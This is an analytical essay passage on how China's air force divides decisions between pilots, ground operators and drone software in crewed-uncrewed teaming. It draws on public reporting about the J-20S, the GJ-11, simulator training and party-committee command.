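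An air force can also reduce the pilot's workload by adding a second crew member. The South China Morning Post reports that CCTV showed an animation in 2022 of a two-seat J-20 controlling a formation of stealth drones on a strike, and that observers believe the second seat is for a drone controller. Two people could supervise four drones far more closely than one could while flying. But the air force would have to risk a second person on each mission and decide whether the officer in the back seat may order an attack without the pilot's consent. The answer is not obvious if that officer knows more about the situation and the pilot has the higher rank.

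Zhao and Lü distinguish three levels of control that an aircraft's crew can have over a drone. At the first, the crew receives data directly from the drone's sensors. At the second, it also controls what the drone carries, such as a camera, a jammer or a weapon. At the third, it also controls the drone's movements. These closely match the middle levels of NATO's scale of drone control.

The two authors argue that more control is not always better. They give the example of a long-range reconnaissance drone working with a ground unit that fires at distant targets. The unit needs the drone's data to choose targets, guide its fire and assess the damage, but a control station in the rear should keep flying the drone. If the unit's soldiers also had to fly the drone or operate its camera, they would have less attention for their own work and the result might be worse.

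In another example, a reconnaissance drone could send its data straight to a ground-based warning radar unit, but the radar crew would then have to process two streams of information. Zhao and Lü would rather have the drone's control station process the data first and pass it to a joint air-defence centre, which combines it with other information. They warn against teaming crewed and uncrewed forces for its own sake.

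Their levels are therefore choices for a particular mission, whereas the three-stage scheme and Chai's forecast describe progress in one direction. This difference matters for the slogan. In Zhao and Lü's view, an air force with excellent autonomous drones might still keep a person in close control of some of them, just as an officer with a capable deputy still handles certain matters himself. Someone who believes in stages would be more likely to see that as backward.

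### Command by intervention, step by step

Chinese concepts of air teaming often give the crewed aircraft command by intervention over drones that sense, jam, act as decoys or strike. How much the pilot commands depends on who finds a contact, who identifies it, who assigns an aircraft to deal with it, and who authorises the action.

Sensing is the simplest case. CNA's article on sixth-generation fighters describes a Chinese concept in which a crewed aircraft sends drones forward to extend its targeting range. The pilot assigns the search, a drone finds the contact, and software on the drone or in the fighter probably proposes an identification. The pilot then decides whether to fire his own missile. He formally has full authority over the shot, but because only the drone has detected the target, he may have no other data to check the identification against.

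In another concept, drones "kick in the door" by jamming or deceiving enemy air defences, and the crewed fighter follows with precision strikes. Here too the pilot controls the lethal strikes. But jamming must respond to the enemy's signals as they appear, so the software would have to find, recognise and react to a radar by itself. The pilot authorises all of these reactions together when he assigns the task. This seems reasonable once a war is under way. Before then, a government may regard the jamming of its radars as the start of an attack, so the pilot would want to approve it more deliberately.

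An unarmed decoy can start a fight. Aida describes how Russian forces used drones as bait in Ukraine. When Ukrainian crews switched on their radars in response, Russian fighters fired at the radars. Whoever sends a decoy wants the enemy to react, and so takes responsibility for the provocation. The drone does not have to identify anything and needs no permission in flight, because a person already made the only decision that matters by launching it.

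The enemy can use bait too. On the same newspaper page as Zhao and Lü, Si Libu wrote that commanders need to recognise the right moment to act. He warned that both sides in a war hide their weaknesses and may show false openings to lure an impatient opponent. He recalled a 1947 campaign in Shandong, where Communist commanders followed instructions to wait, withdrew their main force, and destroyed an isolated Nationalist division once it had advanced too far. Si thought that combining computer analysis with commanders' judgement would help the technically stronger side find real opportunities. The enemy could easily lure software that attacks whenever a target meets its criteria, since it would need only to discover the criteria, whereas a pilot can also fall for bait but may ask why the opening exists.

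All four choices arise together only when the drone itself carries the missile. The drone finds the target, its software identifies it, and software in the fighter may assign the attack, so the pilot's only certain contribution is authorisation. "Intervention" is an ambiguous word for that, because it could mean approving the shot or only being able to veto it.

### One commander or a chain

The analysts Chen and Stewart found only two control architectures in Chinese writing on teaming, centralised and hierarchical. In a centralised formation, the crewed aircraft gives each drone its tasks. In a hierarchical one, it gives a broader task to an intermediate level, such as a lead drone, which divides the work among the other drones.

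The difference affects the pilot's workload. Suppose each of four drones needs a decision from Liu once a minute, and each decision takes him ten seconds. Under centralised control, he spends 40 seconds of every minute on these decisions. Six drones would take up the whole minute, and with more than six he would fall behind. If a lead drone instead combines the four requests into one proposal that Liu can check in 20 seconds, he saves 20 seconds a minute and can command more drones.

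Liu also can't see how the lead drone chose which drone should approach which contact, which contacts to ignore, and perhaps which sensor to rely on when two disagreed. He can reject the whole proposal, but he can't easily see what a better one would have looked like. Under centralised control he would know more about each decision but have less time to think about it.

Engineers also design a third architecture, distributed control, in which drones agree on tasks among themselves without a leader. Its absence from Chinese work on teaming is not very surprising, since a formation headed by a crewed fighter already has a leader, and distributed control fits better with swarms, which Chinese authors often treat as a separate subject. The absence also suits an army whose officers put much weight on unified command. Aida quotes a September 2023 article by Bao Zhenfeng and Li Geng of the Air Force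 Command College, who warned that air operations that stray from the joint aim can no longer take part in "system" fighting under centralised command.

Bao and Li were discussing campaigns, however, and centralised command of a campaign does not require centralised control of four drones. A theatre headquarters could decide every objective and still leave the formation's internal arrangements to its leader. A hierarchy also does not guarantee that a person makes the important decisions. If a lead drone can assign attacks and the pilot only vetoes them, the formation has a clear chain of command with the pilot at the top, but the drone makes most of the command decisions.

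### The reasons for keeping a pilot

Chinese analysts whom CNA cites worry that drone swarms depend on satellite communications and data links that may fail in wartime, because an enemy could jam them or destroy part of the network with a missile. They also think that terrain, smoke and dummy targets can confuse a drone's sensors in cases where they would not fool a human eye. Because of these weaknesses and the inflexibility of autonomous systems, many of them want a crewed fighter in the formation, alongside drones that are cheap, feel no fear and can get close to a target.

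In each of the Chinese concepts that CNA describes, the fighter sends its orders from outside the range of enemy weapons so that the pilot survives. A short radio link between two aircraft need not pass through a satellite, but the link gets longer the farther back the pilot stays. In April 2023 Bao, Li Geng and a third author, Qu Min, wrote that ground-based missiles with ranges of hundreds of kilometres would force attackers to fire from almost 1,000 kilometres away, and that such "non-contact" fighting would become the main form of air operations.

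Distance also weakens the argument about the pilot's eyesight. A pilot who could recognise a dummy target from nearby sees it only through the drones' cameras when he flies far behind them. He may still interpret the images better than the software does, but a ground operator could do that too. The remaining argument is that the pilot can change the plan when something happens that the programmers did not foresee. This is a good argument for having a person in charge of the formation, but it favours a person in the air over one on the ground only if the fighter keeps better contact with the drones, which enemy jamming is meant to prevent.

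Aircraft design is consistent with the writings, at least for now. CNA notes that the newest US and Chinese fighters appear to have cockpits. President Trump announced in March 2025 that Boeing would build the F-47 for the US Air Force. Videos of two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft had circulated in December 2024, though neither the Chinese government nor the PLA had confirmed what they were. A pilot in the formation could make the decisions, but whether he does depends on the software and the rules, which an air force can change more quickly than an airframe.

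### Software and autonomy: the American comparison

Shanshan Mei's RAND report *The People's Liberation Army's Approach to Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2025) examines the PLA's ideas about teaming and its efforts to bring autonomous systems into air operations, partly to inform the US Air Force's planning and investment. According to Royal Australian Air Force teaching material, the PLA concentrates on better software and algorithms to integrate autonomous systems, while the United States emphasizes advanced autonomy.

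The two emphases overlap because autonomy is itself software, so it makes most sense to contrast improving the connection between crew and drone with improving the drone itself. Work on the connection covers programs that help a crew give orders, share data and divide tasks, which Zhao and Lü asked for in the cockpit. Work on the drone covers what it can do without help. An air force that works mainly on the connection keeps its pilots busy with the drones and suffers more when the connection fails, while one that works mainly on the drone copes better with such failures but has to trust the machine more.

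American experiments show the second emphasis fairly clearly. According to CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, Lockheed Martin paired an uncrewed F-16 with a crewed ground station in 2017 to test autonomous flight during simulated strikes on ground targets. In 2023 the US Air Force unveiled Project Venom, a series of experiments that load autonomous code into six F-16s and try it on a range of missions. These tests concern how well the software flies and fights. A separate Pentagon directive covers the approval of attacks. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that does not demand approval of each shot.

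The comparison does not show that China is more cautious than the United States. Zhao and Lü wanted more autonomous drones as well as better cockpit software, and they took a foreign system as their model for the software. Ditter finds Chinese authors who believe that their country has matched or even passed the United States in swarm technology, while the technical authors in CNA's article consider Chinese autonomy inadequate. The technical authors may be building the connection first because the autonomous drone isn't ready. Ditter also points out that the same drone can perform many missions depending on its programming, so counting airframes reveals little about either side's progress.

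### One engagement, three states of the data link

In the opening example, a drone far ahead of Liu has the better shot at a possible enemy. The PLA does not publish its rules for such a case, so the following account applies the concepts above to it.

| Decision | Link intact | Link degraded | Link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the contact | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Identifying it | Software proposes, Liu checks | Software; Liu sees a late or partial picture | Software alone |
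| Assigning an aircraft | Software proposes, Liu can change it | The last orders to arrive, or a lead drone | Orders loaded before take-off, or a lead drone |
| Authorising the shot | Liu | Liu, if his answer arrives in time | Whoever set the rule for a lost link |

The concepts work roughly as intended while the link is intact. The drone reports the contact, and software in the J-20 compares it with other information, labels it and suggests which aircraft should respond. Under Zhao and Lü's scheme the attack should surely count as a key event, so Liu confirms or refuses it. He can also send another drone for a second look, which would give him independent evidence about the label, if the other drones do not need his attention at the same moment.

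A degraded link delays messages, shortens them or loses some of them. Suppose each message takes ten seconds to arrive and Liu needs ten seconds to decide. The drone's request, his decision and his reply then take 30 seconds in total. At the distance and speeds of the opening example, the drone and the contact are about 16 kilometres closer when his answer arrives, and about a third of the available time has gone. His answer is also based on old information. The contact may have since turned away, which would be a reason to cancel an attack he has just approved.

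The delay undermines a veto more than an approval. If the drone needs approval, a late answer delays or prevents the shot. If it attacks unless Liu objects, the software has to wait long enough for his objection to arrive, which takes at least two message delays plus his thinking time, or 30 seconds in this example. If the designers set the waiting period at 15 seconds, which would be enough with a good link, the drone would fire before his objection reached it. He would still be the supervisor under the regulations, but he could not stop the attack. Designers could make the waiting period grow with the delay, or require approval whenever the link falls below a certain quality.

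If an enemy jams the link, a drone that needs approval to fire must hold its fire, while one that may fire unless stopped can attack with no human check left. "Command by intervention" normally refers to the second arrangement, so anyone who adopts it has to specify what happens when no one can intervene.

Once the link to the J-20 fails completely, Liu can no longer make decisions for the drone. Someone else, perhaps a ground controller with a different channel, may still be able to reach it, as in Zhao and Lü's example of a control station that keeps flying the aircraft while others use its data. The formation then needs a rule, agreed before take-off, for when the controller takes over and what he inherits. Otherwise, if the link came and went, Liu and the controller could send contradictory orders, and the drone would follow whichever arrived last.

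If a drone loses its link, it follows orders set in advance for that case. The orders might send it home, and then the enemy can remove it from the fight by jamming alone. They might let it continue to observe, jam or act as a decoy but forbid it to fire. Or they might let it attack within fixed limits, such as only certain types of aircraft in a certain area. This last option is probably close to what Chai means by "limited autonomous" combat. It gives the software the most freedom in conditions that suit it poorly, because there is jamming, there may well be false targets, and no one can correct a mistake.

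The right choice depends more on the political situation than on the technology. On a peacetime patrol, a drone that has lost contact should almost certainly not fire, because a wrong identification could start a war. In a war that has already begun, with no civilian aircraft nearby, a commander might accept the third rule to keep the drone useful. In each case a person has made the decision hours earlier, without knowing about this particular aircraft. Liu may not have taken part in that decision, although he will be the nearest person when the missile launches.

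## What has been simulated and flown since 2021

No public account describes a Chinese drone firing on the orders of a pilot in a nearby fighter. Since 2021, though, state media and engineers have described simulations, exercises and flights that each include part of this: a program that fights alone, a drone that fires missiles with fighters somewhere behind it, a fighter and a drone in formation, an operator who releases a weapon. Most of these events reveal little about who authorises a shot, because a J-20 and a drone can fly within sight of each other while a crew on the ground controls the drone's weapons. Better evidence would show who found the target, who released the weapon and whose permission that person needed.

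### The program that beat Fang Guoyu

In early summer 2021, a program shot down Fang Guoyu in a simulated air battle. Fang led a group in an aviation brigade of the Central Theatre Command's air force and had become known through earlier combat exercises. The technology site Interesting Engineering, citing PLA Daily via the state newspaper Global Times, reported that the program had previously beaten him and other leading pilots.

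The brigade's commander, Du Jianfeng, praised the program's flying and its "errorless tactical decisions", and called it a valuable opponent for honing his pilots' skills. He treats the program as training equipment whose value lies in producing better pilots, a view that fits easily with Mao's slogan. But he also credited it with tactical judgement, a quality that defenders of human control usually reserve for people. An air force that accepted his assessment might ask why a program that makes better tactical decisions than its pilots should be used only to train them.

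In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which a program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated rounds. Javorsek, an air force colonel, explained that the agency wanted software to handle manoeuvre and rapid decisions so that the pilot could become a battle manager. Observers whom Global Times quoted on Fang's defeat similarly expected AI to help Chinese pilots make decisions in flight.

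A duel tests only some of the decisions in dispute. The exercise identified the other aircraft as the enemy and gave both Fang and the program permission to shoot. The program had to choose how to turn and when to fire, but it didn't have to determine whether the contact was an airliner, which is the question that matters most when Liu's drone finds an unidentified aircraft over the sea. Interesting Engineering doesn't give the number of fights or describe the data the program received. A program that receives its opponent's exact position has an advantage that no radar would give it.

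### A drone fires while two fighters wait

In August 2023 CCTV broadcast an exercise with two J-16 fighters and a GJ-2, a propeller-driven reconnaissance drone that carries missiles. According to DefenseMirror's *Chinese Air Force Demos Fighter Jet- Attack Drone Teaming* (2023), the drone took off from an undisclosed airfield while the J-16s waited behind it, and later fired missiles at targets. CCTV did not explain what the fighters did.

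Fu Qianshao, a Chinese aviation expert, described to Global Times three ways the fighters and the drone could work together. The slow drone could leave early and the fighters could join it briefly over the target. The fighters could arrive first, win control of the air, make the first attack and leave the drone to watch over the area. Or the drone could scout and call in the fighters when needed. Fu said that in every case data links would let the aircraft share data and divide up missions. He was describing what such a force could do, so his remarks are not evidence of what the J-16s did that day. The third possibility reverses the usual picture of a pilot commanding drones, because the drone's operator calls in the pilots.

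Li Yang, who headed an air force drone group, told CCTV that future war would be a contest of cognition, decided by the ideas and cognition of the people who operate unmanned weapons. This repeats Mao's slogan but narrows "the people" to the operators, whom Jia Yushu expected machines to displace first. Li commanded operators, so he had a reason to rate them highly. Still, his remark fits the most likely explanation of the missile shots, that a crew at a ground station fired them, as crews of such drones normally do.

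### Ten decisions a second

In October 2024, the Chinese *Journal of Detection & Control* published a paper on a system that can turn a drone's sensor data into commands up to ten times a second. Its researchers came from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which developed the J-20. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* describes how the system works. It analyses the sensor data using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. It turns the result into numbers and then into sentences, which it passes to a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. It then translates the model's answer into commands for the drone, for example to a jammer that creates false targets on an enemy's radar screen.

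The researchers reported that the combination made better decisions in air combat than either reinforcement learning alone or skilled human operators. The project was still in testing, and The Decoder does not report the scenario, number of trials or margin of victory. If the task was jamming, the win over human operators is less surprising, because a person responding to a changing radar signal loses most of the available time to reacting. The machine would have an advantage even if its judgement were no better.

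No one can approve ten decisions a second, because most people need more than a tenth of a second just to respond to a flash of light. In the minute and a half of the opening example, the program could revise its attack about 900 times. A pilot could allow or forbid jamming as a whole, and perhaps stop it, but could not choose the individual actions.

The use of ordinary language might help investigators afterwards, because they could read what the system passed to the model and what the model answered. Most neural networks don't produce such a readable record. Investigators would have to treat the text with care, because a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. The researchers trained the model on radar and electronic-warfare literature and on classified material, including combat logs, weapons inventories and manuals. China's air force has not fought a war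 for decades, so most recent logs presumably come from exercises, and the model would have learned how Chinese pilots fight each other.

### The tests at Wuhu

The air force itself had apparently begun trying out mixed formations by then. In June 2026 the China Aerospace Studies Institute published a study by the analyst Tirk on the 9th Aviation Brigade, which flies J-20s from Wuhu in Anhui province under the Eastern Theatre Command and was among the first to receive the fighter. According to the study, the brigade supported the testing of new combat methods from 2024, including "coordinated penetration", in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft enter defended airspace together.

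Tirk's evidence for these tests is a claim by a maintainer, one of the people who service the aircraft. This is decent evidence that something happened, since a maintainer knows which aircraft he prepared and roughly what for. But he would have little reason to know how the formation worked in the air, including whether the J-20's pilot could order a drone to fire or whether the drones carried weapons. Indian Defence News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training*, which summarises the study, does not name the type of drone.

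The study makes it more likely that the air force had practised for a year or more before it showed a mixed formation to the public.

### The second seat of the J-20S

The J-20S, the two-seat version of the J-20, is the clearest physical sign of how Chinese designers expect to control drones from the air. CCTV's 2022 animation showed it commanding three GJ-11 drones. China presented it as an airborne tactical command centre at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, and it led a formation of J-20s over the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025.

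Moriki Aita (also spelled Aida) gives the fullest account of the second seat in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (2025). As Aita describes the concept, the rear crew member controls several drones in real time from far behind them, while AI helps with the heavy load of information. Aita adds that Chinese officials stressed the aircraft's high-capacity links to ground radars and to BeiDou, China's satellite system.

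This gives the person in the rear a job but does not settle how much authority he has. An air force could let him steer the drones and point their sensors, but allow only the pilot or a commander on the ground to fire missiles. The links to the ground make the last option easier, because a headquarters that receives the same picture as the rear seat can make the decision itself and have the crew pass it on.

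Aita draws some bold conclusions from parades, airshows and official statements. Major General Wu Zeke said before the Beijing parade that all the equipment on show would be in active service. Aita infers that a redesigned stealth drone, carried through the city on a truck, was very probably already in mass production, though he acknowledges that this takes the officials at face value. The display itself showed little more than the drone's shape. Aita also thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous drones make strike decisions, but this is a forecast, and the parade provided no evidence for or against it.

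At the airshow, a stealth drone called the FH-97, built as a companion for crewed fighters, stood on display with the PL-15, a long-range air-to-air missile. Chinese manufacturers therefore intend at least some of these drones to attack aircraft with the weapon that makes Liu's case difficult.

### The film of November 2025

The first real footage of a J-20 flying with a drone showed the ordinary single-seat version. On 11 November 2025 the air force marked its 76th anniversary with a short film, *Far-Reaching Dreams*, in which a GJ-11 drone leaves its hangar, takes off and joins a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic warfare fighter. The GJ-11 flies in front of the other two.

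The clip's soundtrack is more informative than its pictures. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) reports that a controller, either on the ground or in a radar aircraft, tells the J-20's pilot that the drone, Xuanlong 08, has reached position 6. The pilot confirms and reports "cooperation with Xuanlong established". So someone other than the pilot was tracking the drone until it arrived, and something then changed between the two aircraft.

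The pilot's words on the radio fit all three levels of control that Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong distinguished. He may have taken over the drone, or he may have opened a data link while a ground crew kept flying it. The Aviationist could not tell whether the drone had flown by itself or under ground control before the exchange. A scriptwriter may also have written the exchange, since it comes from an anniversary film.

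The film shows formation flying but no jamming, target search or weapons fire. Commentators claimed much more. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military analyst, said the J-16D would jam hostile radars while the two stealth aircraft broke through, with the GJ-11 as an extension of the crewed aircraft. Wang Ya'nan, who edits *Aerospace Knowledge*, thought the drone could carry weapons and scout ahead, or protect the fighters. La Razón's *China muestra por primera vez una formación de aeronaves de combate colaborativas* (2025) reports that both men saw a certain maturity in China's efforts, while CCTV said only that the images probably came from training.

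Wei's *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed J-20* calls the film China's first public showing of its teaming technology. CCTV had shown a drone and two J-16s two years earlier, in 2023, so the claim holds only if one discounts that broadcast. There is some reason to do so, because the broadcast did not show the aircraft communicating, whereas the pilot in the film at least says that they do.

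The film also weakens the case that a second seat is necessary, although the J-20's pilot had only one drone to manage and keeping it in formation is a light task. If one pilot can lead a GJ-11, the rear seat may be meant for more drones or harder missions.

### Wingmen that exist only in the simulator

Training reports since then have been more about ordinary pilots than showpieces. In December 2025, PLA Daily described a Central Theatre Command pilot who flew a series of simulated battles alongside simulator-generated drones, against soldiers operating real equipment thousands of kilometres away.

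By August 2026 the air force had simulators for the J-20, J-16 and J-10C that let pilots on the ground join a battle with colleagues in the air. Global Times' *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training* quotes a pilot who said the connection let them be bolder in developing tactics. Human pilots flew both the real fighters and the virtual ones. Zhang Junshe, a military analyst, expected the recorded data to help engineers build AI pilots that learn from it instead of following written rules, and suggested adding AI-flown aircraft to the exercises. If he is right, pilots who use these simulators are also producing training data for AI that could replace them, as Fang's colleagues may have done in 2021.

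In November 2026, PLA Daily reported that an aviation brigade of the Southern Theatre Command had added drone wingmen to the ground simulators its younger pilots train on. According to UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to pilot training*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*, the pilots fight successive engagements against a simulated enemy that attacks in waves and under electromagnetic interference. PLA Daily did not name the brigade or its aircraft, but the accompanying photograph showed a J-16 from the unit.

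The report shows that teaming has moved beyond specialised units like the one at Wuhu. A brigade would be unlikely to use junior pilots' simulator hours on it if the air force regarded mixed formations as a distant possibility. The drones in this training are simulated, and the brigade may not own any real ones, so the Indian Defence News headline that AI-powered wingmen have "joined" training is exaggerated.

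PLA Daily did not report whether the young pilots in the simulated battles assigned targets to the drones, approved their shots or just fought beside them, so it remains unknown who makes the decisions. A simulator could easily provide the answer by recording every proposal from the drones and every time the pilot refused one or answered too late, but the PLA has published no such figures.

Pilots can also learn bad habits in simulators. If the designers let a simulated drone identify every target correctly, a pilot will learn over hundreds of battles that checking is a waste of time. He would then take that habit to a real aircraft whose sensors make mistakes. The electromagnetic interference in the Southern Theatre Command's scenarios may guard against this, provided that it also corrupts the drones' reports and doesn't only degrade the pilot's own radar.

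### Readable rules and a leader that moves

Chinese engineers have also proposed more radical changes on paper. In 2026 Ding and three co-authors published a combat strategy for mixed formations that they describe as rule-driven and "fully interpretable". A rule in such a system has roughly the form "if the enemy is within this range and the drone is ahead of the fighter, then attack". People can read such rules, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers.

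Readable rules would let people make most of their decisions before the flight. An officer could go through the list, strike out a rule he disliked and know afterwards which rule had produced a shot. This partly answers the complaint about black boxes. However, a clear rule still gives the wrong result if the sensor feeding it mistakes an airliner for a bomber, and an officer who approves 300 sensible rules separately may not foresee their combined effect. Chinese engineers have not settled on this approach either. Lü Maolong and Ding Chenbo, apparently two of the same four authors, had published a strategy in 2025 in which a drone learns to perceive, plan and steer by reinforcement learning.

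Zhang Dong, the chief flight-control designer at an institute that helped develop the new tailless fighter known abroad as the J-50, led a study in 2026 that deals more directly with authority. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, the pilot gives tactical orders and the flight-control system turns them into aircraft movements. If the pilot is incapacitated, the aircraft protects itself and continues the mission he had already set, as far as it can.

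Zhang's group would also do away with the fixed formation leader. The network would coordinate the aircraft's positions and routes, their use of the radio spectrum and the periods in which each may use its weapons, and it would assign tasks as the battle changed. When one aircraft broke down or left the fight, the others would reorganise and share its unfinished work. This would be made possible by a "virtual leader", a term engineers generally use for a computed reference that every aircraft follows. In this study the reference moves, so the formation never depends on one permanent centre. The network might one day include the J-20, the Y-20 transport and the H-20, a bomber still in development.

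Chen and Stewart had found no such distributed control in Chinese writing on teaming. Zhang's proposal is the exception, and it creates a problem that a formation with a fixed crewed leader avoids. If the J-20 is shot down, the system passes its tasks, such as finding targets, to the remaining aircraft. Whether it also passes on the approval of attacks depends on how the designers classify approval. If they treat it as another task, it will pass to a drone without anyone having decided that drones may approve attacks. If they reserve it for a person, the formation needs a second human who can take over, in another cockpit or on the ground, and a working link to that person.

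The group would keep conventional systems in control of the aircraft's stability, control surfaces and flight limits, because engineers cannot fully explain or verify what learned software does. AI would work in an outer layer on tactics, routes, coordination and the use of payloads, and the inner layer would block any command that endangered the aircraft. This arrangement protects the aircraft well but does not protect the people it targets, since a command to attack the wrong target can be safe to fly. The kind of verification the group wants before trusting AI with the flight controls would be at least as valuable before trusting it with weapons.

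Nobody has flown any of this, and the study does not claim that the J-50 will use it.

### The first strike by a GJ-11

The best public evidence about who controls a weapon came on 9 November 2026, two days before the air force's anniversary, when CCTV reported that the GJ-11 had hit its target with the first shot of its first live-fire strike. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* identifies two of the people responsible as Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, from the first group of women the air force trained in-house as drone operators. They had retrained for the work in five months.

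Operators control the whole flight from a command cabin, sending instructions to adjust the aircraft's attitude as conditions change. Training sessions usually last more than six hours. A transport aircraft can carry the entire cabin to the front.

*China says GJ-11 drone carried out first strike mission*, a UA.News article relaying the American site The War Zone, recounts Shi's description of the strike. Cloud hid the target at first, so the drone made another circuit. Shi then found the target and released the munition. She was in the loop in the strict sense, since a person on the ground found the target, or at least recognised it, and released the weapon. She also did what Chinese defenders of human control say people are for, by noticing that the view was bad and trying again instead of firing at a doubtful picture.

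Shi's account doesn't establish who authorised the strike. The operator who presses the release may need clearance from an officer in the cabin or at a command post, and CCTV said only that Shi and Fu worked closely with their comrades. CCTV gave no date, place or type of weapon. The War Zone found the word "first" puzzling because the GJ-11 has made test flights for years, and suggested that the word might refer to a new weapon or a new way of using the sensors.

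A week later, in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability*, the commentator Zhang Xuefeng said that the drone had achieved combat capability the moment its munition struck the target. One training hit on a ground target with no reported defenses is not enough to show that. Zhang also said the GJ-11 could guide bombs by laser and carry small loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to attack. If so, an operator like Shi might, with a single release, start a search whose outcome she does not control.

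CCTV also showed planning for missions with J-16s and, separately, with J-20s, but no one has reported a fighter taking part in Shi's strike. The clearest evidence of a person controlling the GJ-11 therefore comes from a mission where it apparently had no crewed partner, and the footage of it with crewed partners shows no weapon. The 2023 exercise is the only published case with both fighters and a drone that fired, and CCTV did not report what the fighters did.

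The cabin suggests one way the film and the strike could fit together. Shi's colleagues could fly the GJ-11 and control its weapons while the J-20's pilot received its data and told them what he wanted. The controller's call to the pilot in the film would then make sense. But Indian Defence News' *China Unveils Closer Look At GJ-11 Stealth Combat Drone* (2026) notes that the drone's small nose leaves little room for a radar, which leads some analysts to think it depends partly on targeting data from other aircraft. In that case the fighter may find the target even when an operator on the ground releases the weapon, and "command by intervention" would be the wrong description for the role of either the pilot or the operator. The article concludes that the drone's autonomy and the extent of a pilot's control remain unclear.

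The US Air Force was plainer about a comparable aircraft, the YFQ-44A, a drone meant to fight beside crewed fighters. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, reports that the drone fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target and emphasises that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. "Oversight" is as ambiguous as "intervention", but no Chinese statement about a mixed formation appears to claim even that much.

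## Machine speed and the party committee's authority

When Shi Xiaoran released a munition from the GJ-11, she was carrying out a plan. If that plan raised a major issue, the PLA's rules required a party committee to discuss it first. Chinese writers on AI and command discuss operators like Shi and their commanders at length, but they seldom mention the committee.

Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily printed between January 2018 and June 2026, and kept about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. The number that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. In these articles, operational arguments for human command, such as those about the battlefield or the chain of command, were well over 20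 times as common as arguments about party control.

Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled over those years, so the reassurance has grown little faster than writing on the subject. The search also counted phrases such as "human in the loop", which an author may use for an arrangement he wants to abandon, as Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng did in 2020 when they contrasted it with "data in the loop". But such errors could hardly produce a ratio of 20 to one. Lim cautions that professional responsibility and party control are not separate spheres in the PLA, so an officer who defends the commander's authority may also be defending the officer corps against political interference.

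Two PLA Daily essays from late 2026 fit the pattern. On 5 November the newspaper published the argument that AI has made the battlefield more transparent but has not removed uncertainty from command, because uncertainty is now present, less visibly, in every link of the chain. In a 3 December essay on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms, the author credited algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition, and people with understanding complicated situations, making value judgements and bearing ultimate responsibility. A party committee whose members argue and vote might make better value judgements than one officer, but the author was writing about human wisdom in general.

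The June 2021 PLA Daily article that told party organisations to weigh political consequences also told them to take political responsibility for preparing for war and to make sure that the party's absolute leadership reached every grassroots unit and every soldier. These duties are general enough to apply to a drone unit as well as an infantry company, so the drone unit's committee has to work out what they mean for software.

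The two subjects meet most directly in a laboratory's "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, which Stephen Chen described in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*. A team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing modelled it on human commanders, including their thought patterns, personalities and flaws, and gave it supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. CASAWI's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which retells Chen's report, says the team built it because large simulations need senior commanders to react to unforeseen events, and the PLA has too few available.

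Chen attributes the program's confinement to the principle that the party commands the gun, under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. That principle stops a program from sending the army to war, but it is much less clear about what programs may do at lower levels. Chen adds that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while people keep authority at headquarters. The experiment also gives the program sole supreme authority, which the party doesn't allow its generals. A real Chinese general shares command with a commissar and answers to a committee.

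Analysts therefore have to use the rules on committees and the writing on AI to infer how a committee would lead a formation of fighters and drones. Internal party journals may discuss this more openly than the newspapers do. Lim sensibly treats a gap in PLA Daily's coverage as evidence only of what the institution lets itself print.

### Is shared command too slow?

Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army officer and former attaché in Beijing, argues that the PLA's dual command, in which two leaders have equal power, already makes rapid joint operations harder, and that the problem will grow "as AI systems increasingly demand, rapid, decentralized responses". The Washington Times (2025) summarises his study of Chinese military thought on AI, which the journal *Defense Dossier* published on 31 December 2024. In an email to the newspaper he was more tentative, writing that dual command "may hinder"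 rapid decisions and that the PLA's use of AI is spotty so far.

The argument is strongest for decisions that a headquarters makes in the middle of a mission. Suppose Liu's brigade needs 90 minutes of staff work to change a plan and another 30 for its standing committee to approve the change. The committee takes a quarter of the total time. If software cuts the staff work by 43 per cent, the whole process takes about 81 minutes and the committee's share rises to more than a third. Each further improvement in the staff's tools increases that share, and an officer who wants to save more time will next look at shortening the committee's approval.

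The rules already let a commander act without a committee meeting in an emergency and report afterwards. In a war at machine speed, most things that happen after take-off could count as an emergency. The committee would then keep its full formal authority but seldom use it during combat. This outcome is more likely than the paralysis that critics of dual command usually predict, though it depends on commanders who are willing to invoke the exception and defend themselves later.

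Wortzel also assumes that AI moves decisions down to the people and machines nearest the fight. It may move them up instead if sensors and networks let a distant headquarters see as much as the pilot does. His forecast allows for this, since he expects the PLA's political control and lack of combat experience to produce "a uniquely Chinese path" rather than a copy of the American one.

### How far the PLA has adapted

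The slowness argument overlaps with the older doubt, raised by Wortzel and Wirth, about whether party control leaves enough room for mission command.

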